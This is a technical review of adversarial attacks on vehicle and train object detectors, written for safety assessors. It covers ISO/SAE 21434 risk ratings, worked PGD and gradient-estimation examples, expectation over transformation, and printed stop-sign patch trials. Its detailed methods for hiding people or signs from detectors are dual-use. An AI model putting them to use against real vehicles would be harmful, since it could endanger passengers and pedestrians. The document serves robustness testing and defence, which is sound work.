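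The study also repeats an objection from earlier research that altering a sign at random, without optimisation, may have a similar effect. ISO/SAE 21434 suggests that when several attack paths lead to the same threat, the analyst can rate the threat by the easiest one. This rating hides differences in how long the danger lasts. Anyone can cover a stop sign with a bag, so by this method the sticker adds almost nothing to the risk of a missed sign. But a covered sign also misleads human drivers, and someone will soon report it, while a sticker that looks like graffiti could stay up for weeks and affect only automated cars.

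Hamon and Junklewitz also consider a digital variant, in which attackers break into the car maker's servers and manipulate images across a whole fleet. They expect this would increase the potential harm by orders of magnitude.

### Rating how feasible the attack is

ISO/SAE 21434 lets the manufacturer choose how to rate an attack's feasibility and offers three example methods. The simplest uses only how the attacker reaches the target. It rates an attack over a network "high" and one that requires physical access "very low". Breier and Hou calculate that the second method, based on a common scoring system for software weaknesses, also rates every physical attack "very low", whatever the component's design. With the standard's example risk matrix, such an attack scores at most 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, even if it could kill someone.

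Neither method fits a sticker attack well, because the attacker touches the sign and not the vehicle. An analyst who classifies the attack as "physical" will rate it "very low" without examining the detector.

The third method adds up points for five factors. More points mean a harder attack.

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Time | up to 1 day 0, 1 week 1, 1 month 4, 6 months 17, longer 19 |
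| Expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke 9 |

A sum of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The following ratings apply the method to the two cases, using illustrative values.

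| Attack | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Opportunity | Equipment | Sum | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, new pattern, confidential network data | 17 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 31 | very low |
| Stop sign, new pattern, public networks only | 17 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 24 | low |
| Stop sign, copy of a working pattern | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | high |
| Level crossing, new pattern, public networks only | 17 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 24 | low |
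| Fenced metro track, new pattern, public networks only | 17 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 33 | very low |
| Fenced metro track, copy of a working pattern | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | high |

These ratings depend heavily on the estimate of time. If an expert needed one month instead of six to make a new pattern for the stop sign, the sum would fall from 24 to 11 and the rating would rise from low to high. Hamon and Junklewitz did not report how long their work took, so even the best available study doesn't show which estimate is right.

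Publishing a working pattern changes the result even more. On a fenced metro line, the fence adds 10 points, which isn't enough to bring a copied attack below "high". Breier and Hou point out that evaluators of smart cards rate the effort of inventing an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. ISO/SAE 21434 does not make this distinction, but an applicant can still calculate both sums. Once a pattern that works against a similar detector is public, the sum for repeating the attack is the relevant one. A test can show whether the pattern also works against the detector in question.

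Secrecy can greatly affect the rating under this method. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026) compares two attacks on vehicle control, one of which requires confidential design data. The attack that does not need the data had a sum 13 points lower and a feasibility rating two levels higher. An applicant who claims points for secret parameters should therefore first check whether attacks developed on public neural networks also work on the detector.

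Researchers who have ranked attacks on vehicle cameras disagree about which matter most. In the survey *SoK*, Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) rated attacks using all the ISO/SAE 21434 factors except time. They rated printed patterns as low or medium risk, mostly because the attacker needs knowledge of the network or special equipment. They rated most projector and laser attacks as high risk because these work without any knowledge of the system.

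Chakraborty and Chen (2024) reviewed 56 papers in *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles* and arrived at nearly the opposite order. They ranked attacks by how likely people are to use them in daily life, and put printed images, patches and camouflage coverings at the top. One laser attack had a high success rate, but its equipment costs about $10,000, is hard to carry and is visible to everyone in the street. Their ranking is the better guide to which attack to test first, because real attackers have to pay for their equipment and avoid attention, but it doesn't measure how much harm an attack would do. Printed images include a plain poster of a person that makes a car brake, so some appearing attacks require no technical skill.

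### How the hazard differs between road and rail

Trains can't steer around an obstacle, and they take much longer to stop than cars at the same speed because steel wheels have little grip on steel rails. Kageyama (2024), in *Obstacle Detection using Camera and LiDAR for Train Forward Surveillance*, notes that Japan has not yet established how well sensors must perform for a train to brake in time.

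A train's fixed route helps an attacker. Its camera passes each point on the line at the same height and in the same position every time, so an attacker can work out the camera's view in advance and use the timetable to predict when the train will pass. A car, by contrast, may approach a sign from different lanes, and the attack on the stop sign failed after small changes of angle.

How easily an attacker can reach the scene varies greatly between railways. Metros mostly run on dedicated tracks, often in tunnels. Main lines have level crossings and long open stretches, and trams share the street with other traffic. Kageyama analysed 8,343 Japanese cases from 20 years in which trains hit obstacles or were seriously delayed by them. People accounted for 57% and cars and motorcycles for 42%, so both often get onto the tracks without an attacker's help.

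The motive is less obvious on a railway. A person on the track who wears a pattern that hides them from the detector mainly endangers themselves. An attacker who wants to harm others would more plausibly place the pattern where people stand or cross, for example on a wall behind a level crossing.

An attacker who only wants to cause disruption would choose an appearing attack. A false emergency stop can throw standing passengers to the floor and hold up the trains behind. If false stops happen often, the operator may be tempted to raise the detector's confidence threshold, which would make real people harder to detect. In Kageyama's design, a poster of a person on a lineside building should not stop the train, because the system raises an alert only for objects within a strip around the rails. On a Japanese line with a gauge of 1,067 mm, the strip is 3.8 m wide.

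The same design also limits hiding attacks because it combines the camera with lidar. If the lidar detects a solid object within the strip that the camera network doesn't recognise, the system still reports it as "unknown". But the system finds the strip from the camera image alone, so the lidar would not help against an attack on the track detection. Kageyama did not test any attacks.

On many railways, an attack on signals would achieve less than an attack on road signs. On lines with signalling in the cab, the train receives its permission to proceed by radio or from equipment in the track, so little changes if a camera misreads a lineside signal. A car may be able to check a stop sign against a map, but the map can be out of date. Neither cars nor trains receive an independent message about a person in their path.

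### How large a pattern looks when the train must brake

A printed pattern can only prevent a train from stopping if the camera can resolve it while there is still time to brake. Its size in the image follows from

size in pixels = focal length in pixels × object size / distance.

The focal length in pixels is the focal length of the lens divided by the width of one pixel on the sensor. A 12 mm lens and pixels 3 thousandths of a millimetre wide give 4,000. The distance a train needs to stop, leaving out any reaction time, is

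d = v² / (2a),

where v is the speed and a the deceleration. At 160 km/h, or 44.4 m/s, and with a deceleration of 0.7 m/s², d is about 1,410 m. The following values all assume the same illustrative camera and brakes.

| Speed | Stopping distance | Height of a 1.7 m person | Width of a 0.6 m patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 km/h | 1,410 m | 5 pixels | under 2 pixels |
| 120 km/h | 790 m | 9 pixels | 3 pixels |
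| 80 km/h | 350 m | 19 pixels | 7 pixels |
| 40 km/h | 88 m | 77 pixels | 27 pixels |
| 25 km/h | 34 m | 197 pixels | 70 pixels |

At 160 km/h, the whole pattern blurs into a spot of mixed colour, but the person is only 5 pixels tall, so the detector would probably miss her even without an attack. In a test with stationary equipment, Kageyama's camera and nine lidar units detected a person at distances of up to 400 m more than 90% of the time. With the assumed brakes, a train can stop within 400 m only if it is travelling at about 85 km/h or less. A train that began braking from 160 km/h at that distance would still be moving at about 135 km/h when it reached the person. For fast trains, sensor range is therefore a more pressing problem than printed patterns.

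The camera does resolve the patch as the train approaches. At 100 m the patch is 24 pixels wide, but at 160 km/h the train is then little more than two seconds away. A hiding attack at that point could prevent a late warning from the horn, but it would no longer affect whether the train stops in time.

When a train travelling at 25 km/h has to start braking, a 0.6 m patch appears 70 pixels wide in the camera image. At speeds up to about 47 km/h, the patch is at least 20 pixels wide at the braking point. Liu and colleagues disabled a detector with a digital patch of 20 by 20 pixels. Fine printed patterns therefore matter most for trams, depots and shunting, where vehicles move slowly and people are close to the track. Trams also brake harder than 0.7 m/s², so they can start braking closer to the patch, where it looks larger. For comparison, a car braking at 7 m/s² from 50 km/h needs about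 14 m to stop, and the same camera would show the patch about 170 pixels wide at that distance.

Driverless metros can also drop into this speed range. *Deep Learning-Based Train Obstacle Detection Technology* (2025) reports that trains must slow to below 25 km/h or stop when a metro's signalling system degrades, and it tests a detection system intended to keep them running safely in that situation. An applicant who rates the camera as only a backup should check what it has to do when the main system is down.

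The calculation depends on the camera, and the same metro system combines a short-focus camera with a telephoto one. At 1,410 m, a lens with five times the assumed focal length would show the patch about 9 pixels wide and the person 24 pixels tall. Any zoom that makes a distant person easier to detect also enlarges the pattern she wears. But many systems shrink the image, and the pattern with it, before passing it to the network, so the tester should calculate pixel sizes from the image the network receives.

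An attacker could also use a pattern wider than 0.6 m. A pattern 3 m wide, on a bridge banner or the side of a lorry waiting at a level crossing, would be about 9 pixels wide at 1,410 m and 34 pixels wide at the stopping distance for 80 km/h.

Light aimed at the lens doesn't follow the formula, because a small lamp or laser can overexpose a large part of the image or create reflections inside the lens. The range of this attack depends on the light's brightness and aim.

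Tampering with the image data works at any speed, since the attacker changes the pixels directly. Kühr and colleagues rated an attack on the cable between camera and computer as low risk because it requires special hardware, several experts and access from within 10 cm. Such access is hard to get on a moving train but much easier on one parked overnight in an unguarded siding.

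## Testing on recorded images

The cheapest way to test a detector against attacks is to alter images that a vehicle has already recorded. The tester runs the detector on labelled images, changes the pixels, runs it again and compares the results. The test doesn't require closing a railway line, and another laboratory can repeat it exactly if it has the same images and network. Nearly all the published evidence on attacks against railway perception comes from such tests.

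### Projected gradient descent

The standard digital attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which requires white-box access. The attacker first needs a single number to push down. For a hiding attack, it can be the sum of the confidence scores of all detected objects,

L(x) = C₁(x) + C₂(x) + … + C_N(x),

where x stands for all the colour values in the image, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Once every confidence is below the detector's threshold, the detector reports nothing.

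Software for training neural networks can also compute how strongly L responds to each colour value. This list of slopes, g, is the gradient. If g₁ is 2, raising the first colour value by 0.01 raises L by about 0.02. For a small change δ to the whole image,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d.

Suppose that no colour value may move by more than α in one step. Each product is then lowest when the colour value moves by the full α against its slope, down if the slope is positive and up if it is negative. The best step is therefore

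δ = −α · sign(g),

and it lowers L by about α times the sum of the slopes, ignoring their signs.

The approximation only holds close to x, so the attacker takes a small step, recomputes the gradient for the new image, and repeats. After each step, the "projection" moves any colour value more than ε from its original back to that limit, and any value below 0 or above 1 back into range.

One step is easy to calculate by hand for an imaginary image with only three colour values, all well away from 0 and 1. The detector detects two people in this image, with confidences of 0.62 and 0.55, and its confidence threshold is 0.50.

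| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the first person's confidence | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| Slope of the second person's confidence | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0.9 |
| Slope of the sum (g) | 1.0 | −1.4 | 1.0 |
| Step with α = 0.02 | −0.02 | +0.02 | −0.02 |

The detector's confidence for the first person changes by −0.024 − 0.016 − 0.002 = −0.042, to 0.578. Its confidence for the second person changes by +0.004 − 0.012 − 0.018 = −0.026, to 0.524. The detector still finds both. If ε is 0.05 and the slopes stay the same, each value has moved by 0.04 after two steps. A third step would increase the change to 0.06, so the projection reduces it to 0.05. The confidences are then 0.515 and 0.485, and the detector no longer finds the second person.

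A real image has far more colour values for the attacker to change. An image of 960 by 540 pixels has 1,555,200, and changing each by 0.02 in a single step lowers L by 0.5 if the average slope is only 0.000016. Together, changes too small for anyone to notice can therefore make the detector miss a person.

The sum of confidences is a convenient target but not always the best one. Lowering a confidence from 0.95 to 0.85 reduces L as much as lowering one from 0.55 to 0.45, although only the second change hides a person at a threshold of 0.50. Non-maximum suppression also complicates the attack. When the best box around a person drops below the threshold, a neighbouring box that the software had been deleting can take its place, so the attacker has to update the list of boxes at every step.

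A detector can appear robust because the tester's attack was weak. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, note that detectors and segmentation networks are much harder to attack well than classifiers. They found that tests using existing attacks had severely overestimated the robustness of segmentation networks. *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) attacked several networks that earlier papers had called robust and found that some were not robust at all. The attacks needed many steps, and the paper recommends using several different attacks.

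An assessor can check the attack by asking for results at ε = 1, where the attacker may replace the whole picture, even with plain grey. Recall should then fall to zero. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the attack.

### Estimating the gradient from outputs

An attacker without the network's parameters cannot compute g, but can estimate it by querying the detector. The attacker picks a random direction u, moves the image slightly forwards and backwards along it, and observes the change in L. The slope along u is

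s = (L(x + σu) − L(x − σu)) / 2σ,

where σ is the size of the move. Multiplying s by u and averaging over many directions gives an estimate of g. For the image with three colour values, four directions are enough.

| Direction u | Slope s along u | s · u |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) |
| (1, 1, −1) | −1.4 | (−1.4, −1.4, 1.4) |
| (1, −1, 1) | 3.4 | (3.4, −3.4, 3.4) |
| (−1, 1, 1) | −1.4 | (1.4, −1.4, −1.4) |
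| Average | | (1.0, −1.4, 1.0) |

The average equals g, and finding it took eight queries. The attack then continues with the same signed step and limit as before.

The estimate is much rougher for a real image. Measuring each of the 1,555,200 colour values with two queries each would take 3.1 million queries for a single step, or 43 hours at 20 images per second. Attackers therefore test far fewer directions, chosen at random. The attack can still work with many wrong signs, because each colour value contributes so little. Random search, another black-box method, doesn't use an estimate. It tries a random change and keeps it if the confidences fall.

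These black-box methods require the attacker to feed the detector thousands of images and read its confidence scores. An attacker can't do that to a passing train, but might manage it in a laboratory after buying a unit of the same type. A manufacturer testing its own detector has the parameters and should normally use them, because the exact gradient makes the test stronger. Black-box methods are more useful to an assessor who receives a sealed unit.

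### Attacks on tram images

The first attacks on a tram's perception seem to date from 2020, when Huang, Liu and colleagues adapted two white-box methods, PGD and the Carlini and Wagner attack, to a Faster R-CNN detector and tram scenes (*Two Improved Methods of Generating Adversarial Examples against Faster R-CNNs*). The Carlini and Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error instead of fixing ε in advance. Both methods could make the detector report a particular wrong class or simply make an error of some kind.

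The abstract describes the attacks as digital, though it also says they work "when trams are running", which could suggest a trial on a moving tram. Both methods produced an altered image within 220 seconds. A tram at 25 km/h covers about 1.5 km in that time, so an attacker using the same hardware could not have computed a new perturbation for each camera frame. They would have had to prepare one that works on many frames, which is harder.

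Two years later, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Example Generation Method for Vehicle Environment Perception System*, attacked the detector YOLOv3, again with white-box access. Their loss was the sum of the confidences, and their step size was 0.02. They used 1,094 images from a tram line in Shenzhen, reduced to 960 by 540 pixels, and 404 street images from Cityscapes, a set of German road scenes. They counted detections using a threshold of 0.5 for both confidence and IoU.

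In the examples shown, YOLOv3 stopped recognising objects after changes of up to 0.05 per colour value, or about 13 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Over the whole test, the hiding attack lowered mAP more than two attacks adapted from research on classifiers did. The paper gives these mAP results only as charts, so later testers have no exact figures to compare with.

Huang and colleagues also ran an altering attack to make the detector label cars as buses, on 115 of the tram images and on the Cityscapes set. They measured recall for cars and precision for buses. Recall for cars would also fall if the detector missed the cars entirely, so precision for buses is the better evidence that the class changed.

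Anyone repeating the experiment would have to fill some gaps. The formulas contain no projection to limit the total change, and without one, ten steps of 0.02 could move a colour value by 0.2. For the altering attack, the text describes lowering the "car" score and raising the "bus" score, but the printed loss has only one sum.

Another of the paper's examples limits the total length of the change, ‖δ‖, to 0.2. If colour values run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly over a 960 by 540 image, each value moves by about 0.00016. That is roughly a 25th of the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, so saving the file would erase the attack. The paper may have used a different scale, but saving an image can still erase a change that is small enough. A tester should therefore save each altered image in the format the camera delivers and load it again before running the detector.

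### Other railway networks

*Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks on High-speed Rail Operating Environment Recognition* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2022) describes a related attack on a classifier that recognises the weather and light around high-speed trains. The network has six classes, such as "fog by day", "rain at night" and "in a tunnel". Its images came from surveillance video recorded during high-speed operation in Jinan and Chongqing.

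The method needs no gradient. It changes each of the 50,176 pixels in turn, records the network's class scores just before the final layer, and ranks the pixels by how much they lower the score of the correct class. It then applies the changes cumulatively in that order until the predicted class changes. Finally, it restores every pixel whose change wasn't needed for that result.

The method fooled the network on 1,792 of 6,000 test images, or 30%, and changed an average of 579 pixels in those images, about 1% of each image. Results varied a lot between classes, with 552 successful attacks on tunnel images and none on images of rain by day. The average excludes the 70% of images on which the attack failed, so it doesn't measure the network's robustness on them, though Gao and colleagues treat 579 as an upper bound on the network's robustness. The search took about ten minutes per image.

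*Robustness Evaluation of Rail Track Detection Models Under Natural and Adversarial Disturbances* (Cui, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports the most dramatic railway figures. The researchers combined simulated rain, snow and fog with two black-box attacks.

| Average drop | Weather and StrRS | Weather and DAG-NES |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.34% | 38.72% |
| Recall | 90.18% | 61.90% |
| mAP at an IoU of 0.50 | 87.20% | 54.43% |
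| mAP averaged over IoU 0.50 to 0.95 | 88.81% | 62.96% |

Judging by its name, DAG-NES combines Xie and colleagues' dense adversary generation (DAG) attack with natural evolution strategies (NES), a way of estimating gradients from random directions. StrRS is probably a form of random search.

Weather and attack together caused these drops, so none can be attributed to the attack alone. The weather's share may be large. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *High Robust Track Surface Defect Detection Method Based on Computer Vision Technique*, retrained a similar railway network on disturbed images and raised its recall on such images by 32.75%, so natural disturbances alone had lowered its recall considerably. It is also unclear whether the percentages are relative changes or percentage points. If recall starts at 0.95, a relative drop of 90.18% leaves 0.09, and a drop of 90.18 percentage points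 leaves 0.05.

The 90% figure probably doesn't show that the attack hides people from trains, because the detector doesn't seem to look for people. The paper's title describes it as a "rail track detection" model. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Rail Detection via Frequency Domain Denoising*, a companion paper on defences by Cui, Zheng and colleagues (2025), objects that nobody had verified attacks on "actual track defect data". The 2024 retraining study, which seems to share two authors with that companion paper, used a YOLOv5 detector to find defects in the track surface in inspection data from real subway lines, and it reported the same four measures.

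The 2025 attacks therefore most likely made an inspection system miss damaged track. Missed damage is a hazard, but it develops between inspections rather than in the seconds before a collision, and maintenance staff have other chances to notice it. An applicant should not cite these results as evidence about obstacle detection.

### Searching for the worst weather

Engineers at Siemens developed a test that uses ordinary disturbances but chooses them as an attacker would. *Data-driven Verification of DNNs for Object Recognition* (Otte, Yang and Oswan, 2024) applies the test to a network that marks the railway track in images from a train's front camera. The research was part of the safe.trAIn project.

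The method has twelve disturbances, including rain, snow, fog, blur and noise. An optimiser picks six, puts them in an order and sets their parameters. Rain alone has six parameters, including the size, density and angle of the drops. Even before any parameters are set, there are 665,280 ways to choose and order six disturbances, which is too many to try. The optimiser therefore chooses its next attempts based on how much each earlier one lowered the network's IoU, here the overlap between the predicted and the true track area. Like a black-box attack, it needs only the network's outputs.

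The search needs limits, because setting the contrast to zero defeats any network. Otte and colleagues tested each parameter separately and capped it at the strength that lowered average IoU over the whole dataset by about 1%. They also sorted the images into 30 groups of similar scenes and searched for one chain per group. A chain that works on hundreds of similar images points to a general weakness, whereas one tailored to a single image may be a fluke.

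The dataset was RailSem19, with 8,500 images taken from trains. The average loss of IoU ranged from 0.08, for instance in scenes with yellow fields, to 0.65 at night and in tunnels. It was 0.42 on city streets and 0.44 in snow scenes with a windscreen wiper in view. Combinations of disturbances can thus be far more harmful than the 1% cap suggests, but not all of the loss comes from combining them. Several disturbances have more than one parameter, and a setting that causes a 1% loss on average may cause a much larger one on dark images.

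The search took about 20 hours to process 300 images on one graphics processor, with 5,000 attempts per group. At that rate, the whole dataset would take nearly 25 days.

This test falls between weather testing and an adversarial attack. It mostly uses disturbances that a camera encounters in service, but a deliberate search chooses the combination. The search adjusts only a few dozen parameters for a whole group of images, whereas PGD adjusts 1.5 million colour values for each image. Otte and colleagues consider common disturbances a more practical concern than malicious inputs, which they think a system will rarely encounter. They are surely right that a system will rarely encounter malicious inputs by accident.

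Some chains do not match real weather. For the snow scenes with a wiper, the optimiser selected blur, noise, a geometric distortion, zoom, rain and padding, in that order. In other groups it put snow near the end, probably because later steps would have weakened its effect, but a real lens would blur the snowflakes along with everything else. Someone who knows the camera should check which chains could occur before anyone spends money on fixing the failures they cause.

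The network had also been trained on RailSem19, so it may have done better on these images than it would on new ones. The result matters most for trains that search for obstacles only near the rails.

### Railway images for testing

Most of these tests can use public data. *RailGoerl24* (Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues, 2025) lists the open datasets recorded by sensors at the front of real trains, plus a few others, such as one filmed from a car driving on tram rails. The Shenzhen tram images are not on the list. Several of the listed datasets suit attack tests.

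| Dataset | Images | Possible target of a test |
|---|---|---|
| RailSem19 (2019) | 8,500 | Track segmentation, people |
| FRSign (2020) | 105,352 | Signals |
| RAWPED (2020) | 26,000 | People |
| Rail-DB (2022) | 7,432 | Position of the rails |
| GERALD (2023) | 5,000 | German main-line signals |
| OSDaR23 (2023) | 1,534 | People, with infrared, radar and lidar data |

*RailVQA* (2026) adds MRSI, which pairs infrared and colour images for use in poor light, and SynRailObs, which contains synthetic images of rare objects on the track.

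Tagiew and colleagues recorded a dataset of people on the track at a test centre in Görlitz. It has 12,205 images with 33,556 boxes around people. The amateur actors included children and elderly people. Some wore warning jackets, and one wore a kangaroo costume. Some scenes show a person lying on the track, which earlier open datasets lack.

The dataset is also limited to recordings from a single day, none of them made at night. For safety, the train always moved away from the actors. The direction doesn't matter for a detector that processes one image at a time, but it means the recordings can't be used to test software that tracks people across frames from an approaching train.

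The lens also limits the Görlitz images, which are suitable for testing slow trains but much less so for fast ones. It covers 85.7° across 1,920 pixels, which gives a focal length of about 1,035 pixels, roughly a quarter of the value assumed in the earlier table of stopping distances. A person 1.7 m tall is 52 pixels high at 34 m, where a train at 25 km/h has to start braking, but only 5 pixels high at 350 m, where a train at 80 km/h has to start braking.

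### From altered pixels to the railway line

A digital attack measures how sensitive the network is, which helps in comparing two versions of a detector or finding the scenes and classes in which it fails first. It doesn't show that anyone could cause the same failure beside a track. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls small changes to every pixel infeasible as a physical attack, because nobody can repaint a whole scene pixel by pixel.

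*REAP* (2023), a benchmark of road scenes with realistic patches, tested existing patch attacks on three detectors and found that the attacks failed on most images. Attacks that make small changes to every pixel, by contrast, succeed nearly 100% of the time.

Results from white-box attacks are also weak evidence of what an attacker without that access could do. In *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025) trained a digital patch against each of seven segmentation networks and tested every patch on all seven, with a patch of random noise as a control. One patch cut the mean IoU from 0.68 to 0.30 on the network it was trained against. No patch lowered the mean IoU of any of the other networks by more than 0.003 compared with the noise. Liu and colleagues' patch, by contrast, transferred almost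 perfectly from one detector to another.

Passing a digital test does not show that a detector can withstand other kinds of attack. A detector that withstands changes of 0.05 to every colour value may still fail against a printed patch, which changes a few thousand values by much more.

A digital test most closely matches an attack that tampers with the image data inside the vehicle. But an attacker who controls the pixels has no reason to keep the changes small, especially on a GoA 4 train, where no driver compares the picture with the view ahead. They could cut a person out of the image or replay footage of an empty track. No detector can find a person who isn't in the image it receives, so protection has to come from securing the data link. The limit ε on the size of the changes doesn't describe a likely attacker and is best understood as a scale for measuring the detector's sensitivity.

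As of October 2026, no physical trial of an attack on a train's perception seems to have been published in English. One may exist in Chinese, the language of two of the four railway attack studies, and manufacturers may have run trials without publishing them. The Tongji University researchers behind the tram attacks did run a physical test, but on a Chinese stop sign. Huang and colleagues report that the attack worked against Faster R-CNN from different distances and angles. An applicant who needs evidence about a printed pattern beside a railway line therefore has to run a trial or argue from results on roads.

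## Testing with physical objects and light

Someone who prints an adversarial pattern can't control the exact pixels the network receives, because the printer, the light, the distance and the camera all change the pattern, and do so differently in every frame. Researchers have tried such patterns in laboratories, car parks and test areas, mostly on traffic signs. Railway testers can adopt their methods, but need longer distances and better controls.

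### Why a pattern fails in a second view

An imaginary patch on a stop sign has four vertical stripes. All four start mid-grey, and the attacker may make each one up to 0.5 darker or lighter on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The camera resolves every stripe close up, but from far away it has only two pixels for the whole patch, and each records the average of two neighbouring stripes. Before the attacker changes the stripes, the detector finds the sign with a confidence of 0.85 in both views, and its threshold is 0.50.

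The table shows how strongly the confidence responds to the brightness of each stripe.

| | Stripe 1 | Stripe 2 | Stripe 3 | Stripe 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope in the near view | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Slope in the far view | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Average slope | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

An attacker who considers only the near view darkens stripes 1 and 3 and lightens stripes 2 and 4. If the slopes stay constant, the near confidence falls by 0.5 × (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.70, to 0.15. But in the far view, each dark stripe blends with a light one into the original grey. The far confidence stays at 0.85, so an approaching car detects the sign long before the pattern starts to work.

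An attacker who uses the average slopes darkens all four stripes. Confidence falls from 0.85 to 0.45 in the near view and from 0.85 to 0.15 in the far view. This pattern is weaker in the near view than the first one, but it hides the sign in both views.

The second pattern is a dark rectangle. Patterns made for real detectors look more complicated, but a tester should check whether a plain or random pattern would have worked as well.

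### Expectation over transformation

Attackers apply the same averaging to a large number of simulated views, a method known as expectation over transformation. They look for the pattern p that minimises

E[L(M_t(x, p))] + λ · TV(p) + NPS(p).

Here x is a background image, t is a random choice of size, rotation, brightness and position, and M_t(x, p) is x with the transformed pattern p pasted in. L is a loss such as the sum of confidences used in digital attacks, and E is its average over all x and t. The other two terms, weighted by λ and explained below, keep the pattern smooth and printable.

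Nobody can average over every possible view. At each step, the attacker instead draws n random views, computes the gradient of the loss in each, and takes the mean:

g ≈ (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_n) / n.

This works because the slope of an average is the average of the slopes. The attacker moves the pattern slightly against g, samples new views and repeats. Colour values must stay between 0 and 1, but the digital attack's limit ε no longer applies.

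Total variation (TV) is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while a row with 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1. The second row's pattern is coarser, so it stays visible under more blurring. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* reports that an earlier smoothing method left the patterns pixelated and that using total variation made them work from further away.

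The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. It is zero if every colour in the pattern is on a list of printable colours.

Attacks on detectors must handle more variation than attacks on classifiers. In the same paper's first experiments, patterns failed as soon as the object moved to another part of the image. The detector, YOLO v2, divides the image into 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each, so different boxes cover the sign when it moves. The researchers therefore placed the sign at random positions and lowered the highest stop-sign probability among all 1,805 boxes.

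Even with a low average, the pattern may fail at a particular distance, and there is no reason to expect it to work in views the attacker never sampled.

### The dispute of 2017 and 2018

By 2017, researchers had printed altered images that fooled classifiers, but they had not varied the camera's distance or angle. Lu, Sibai and colleagues objected that a moving car views a sign from many distances and angles. In *No Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), they tested a YOLO detector on printed road signs. According to *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, their results suggested that fooling YOLO with a physical object is very hard.

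A second paper from the group presented a stop sign that the detector Faster R-CNN missed, but the sign needed what the paper called "extreme patterns". In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) objected that this sign stood out so poorly from its background that even people found it hard to see.

Chen and colleagues used expectation over transformation to attack a Faster R-CNN network. They changed only the red part of a stop sign, so that people could still read the white letters. They designed one pattern to make the network detect a person, another a sports ball, and a third anything but a stop sign. They photographed the printed signs indoors from 15 positions, 1.5 to 12 m away, then drove towards the signs in a car park from about 60 m, at 8 to 24 km/h.

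*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* used either a poster covering the whole stop sign or two rectangular stickers. Its videos began 9 m from the sign and ended when the sign left the frame. The researchers created the patterns using YOLO v2, then ran the videos through Faster R-CNN to test whether the attacks also worked on that detector.

| Trial | Pattern | Photographs or frames with no stop sign reported |
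|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, indoors | "Person" | 14 of 15 |
| | "Sports ball" | 14 of 15 |
| | Any error | 11 of 15 |
| Chen and colleagues, driving | "Person" | 404 of 405 |
| | "Sports ball" | 445 of 445 |
| | Any error | 367 of 367 |
| *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, YOLO v2 | Poster | 202 of 236 indoors, 156 of 215 outdoors |
| | Stickers | 210 of 247 indoors, 146 of 230 outdoors |
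| The same patterns on Faster R-CNN | Poster | 189 of 220 indoors, 84 of 209 outdoors |
| | Stickers | 146 of 248 indoors, 47 of 249 outdoors |

These results disproved the general claim that a moving camera protects a detector. The 2017 findings still held for the patterns tested. Lu and colleagues published theirs in July 2017. The first paper on expectation over transformation appeared slightly later that month, so attackers had not yet started to optimise for many views at once.

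Making the network miss the sign was much easier than making it detect a chosen object. On the drive with the "person" sign, the network detected a person in 190 of 405 frames and nothing in 214. Fainter patterns, closer to the normal red, were much less effective. Indoors, the faint "person" sign worked in only 2 of 15 photographs.

The static test also failed to predict the result of the drive. From 7.6 m indoors, the network recognised the "any error" sign as a stop sign with a confidence of 0.91, but it never did so on the road. The cause is unclear because Chen and colleagues used different cameras for the two tests and the light also differed. At 60° from straight ahead, the network recognised all three signs, which the researchers think happened because they had not simulated oblique views in the optimisation.

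The figures are hard to compare because the papers used different confidence thresholds. Chen and colleagues counted any detection above 0.3. The other paper used 0.1 for YOLO v2 but the default of 0.8 for Faster R-CNN, so a stop sign that Faster R-CNN detected with a confidence of 0.7 counted as hidden. A lower threshold might have cut the transfer rates considerably.

Transfer was also uneven in the tests by Chen and colleagues, who ran the 15 indoor photographs through seven other networks. Six networks found a stop sign in every photograph of the "any error" pattern. The "person" pattern fooled one network in 14 photographs and another in none. An attacker without access to the detector might therefore have to try several patterns, and a detector tested with only one may pass by chance.

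### Patches beneath traffic lights

Traffic lights are harder to reach than signs, and because their appearance changes, one pattern has to work for several states. In *Fool the Stoplight*, Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025) placed a square patch under the light, where people often hang posters, to make a detector classify a red light as green.

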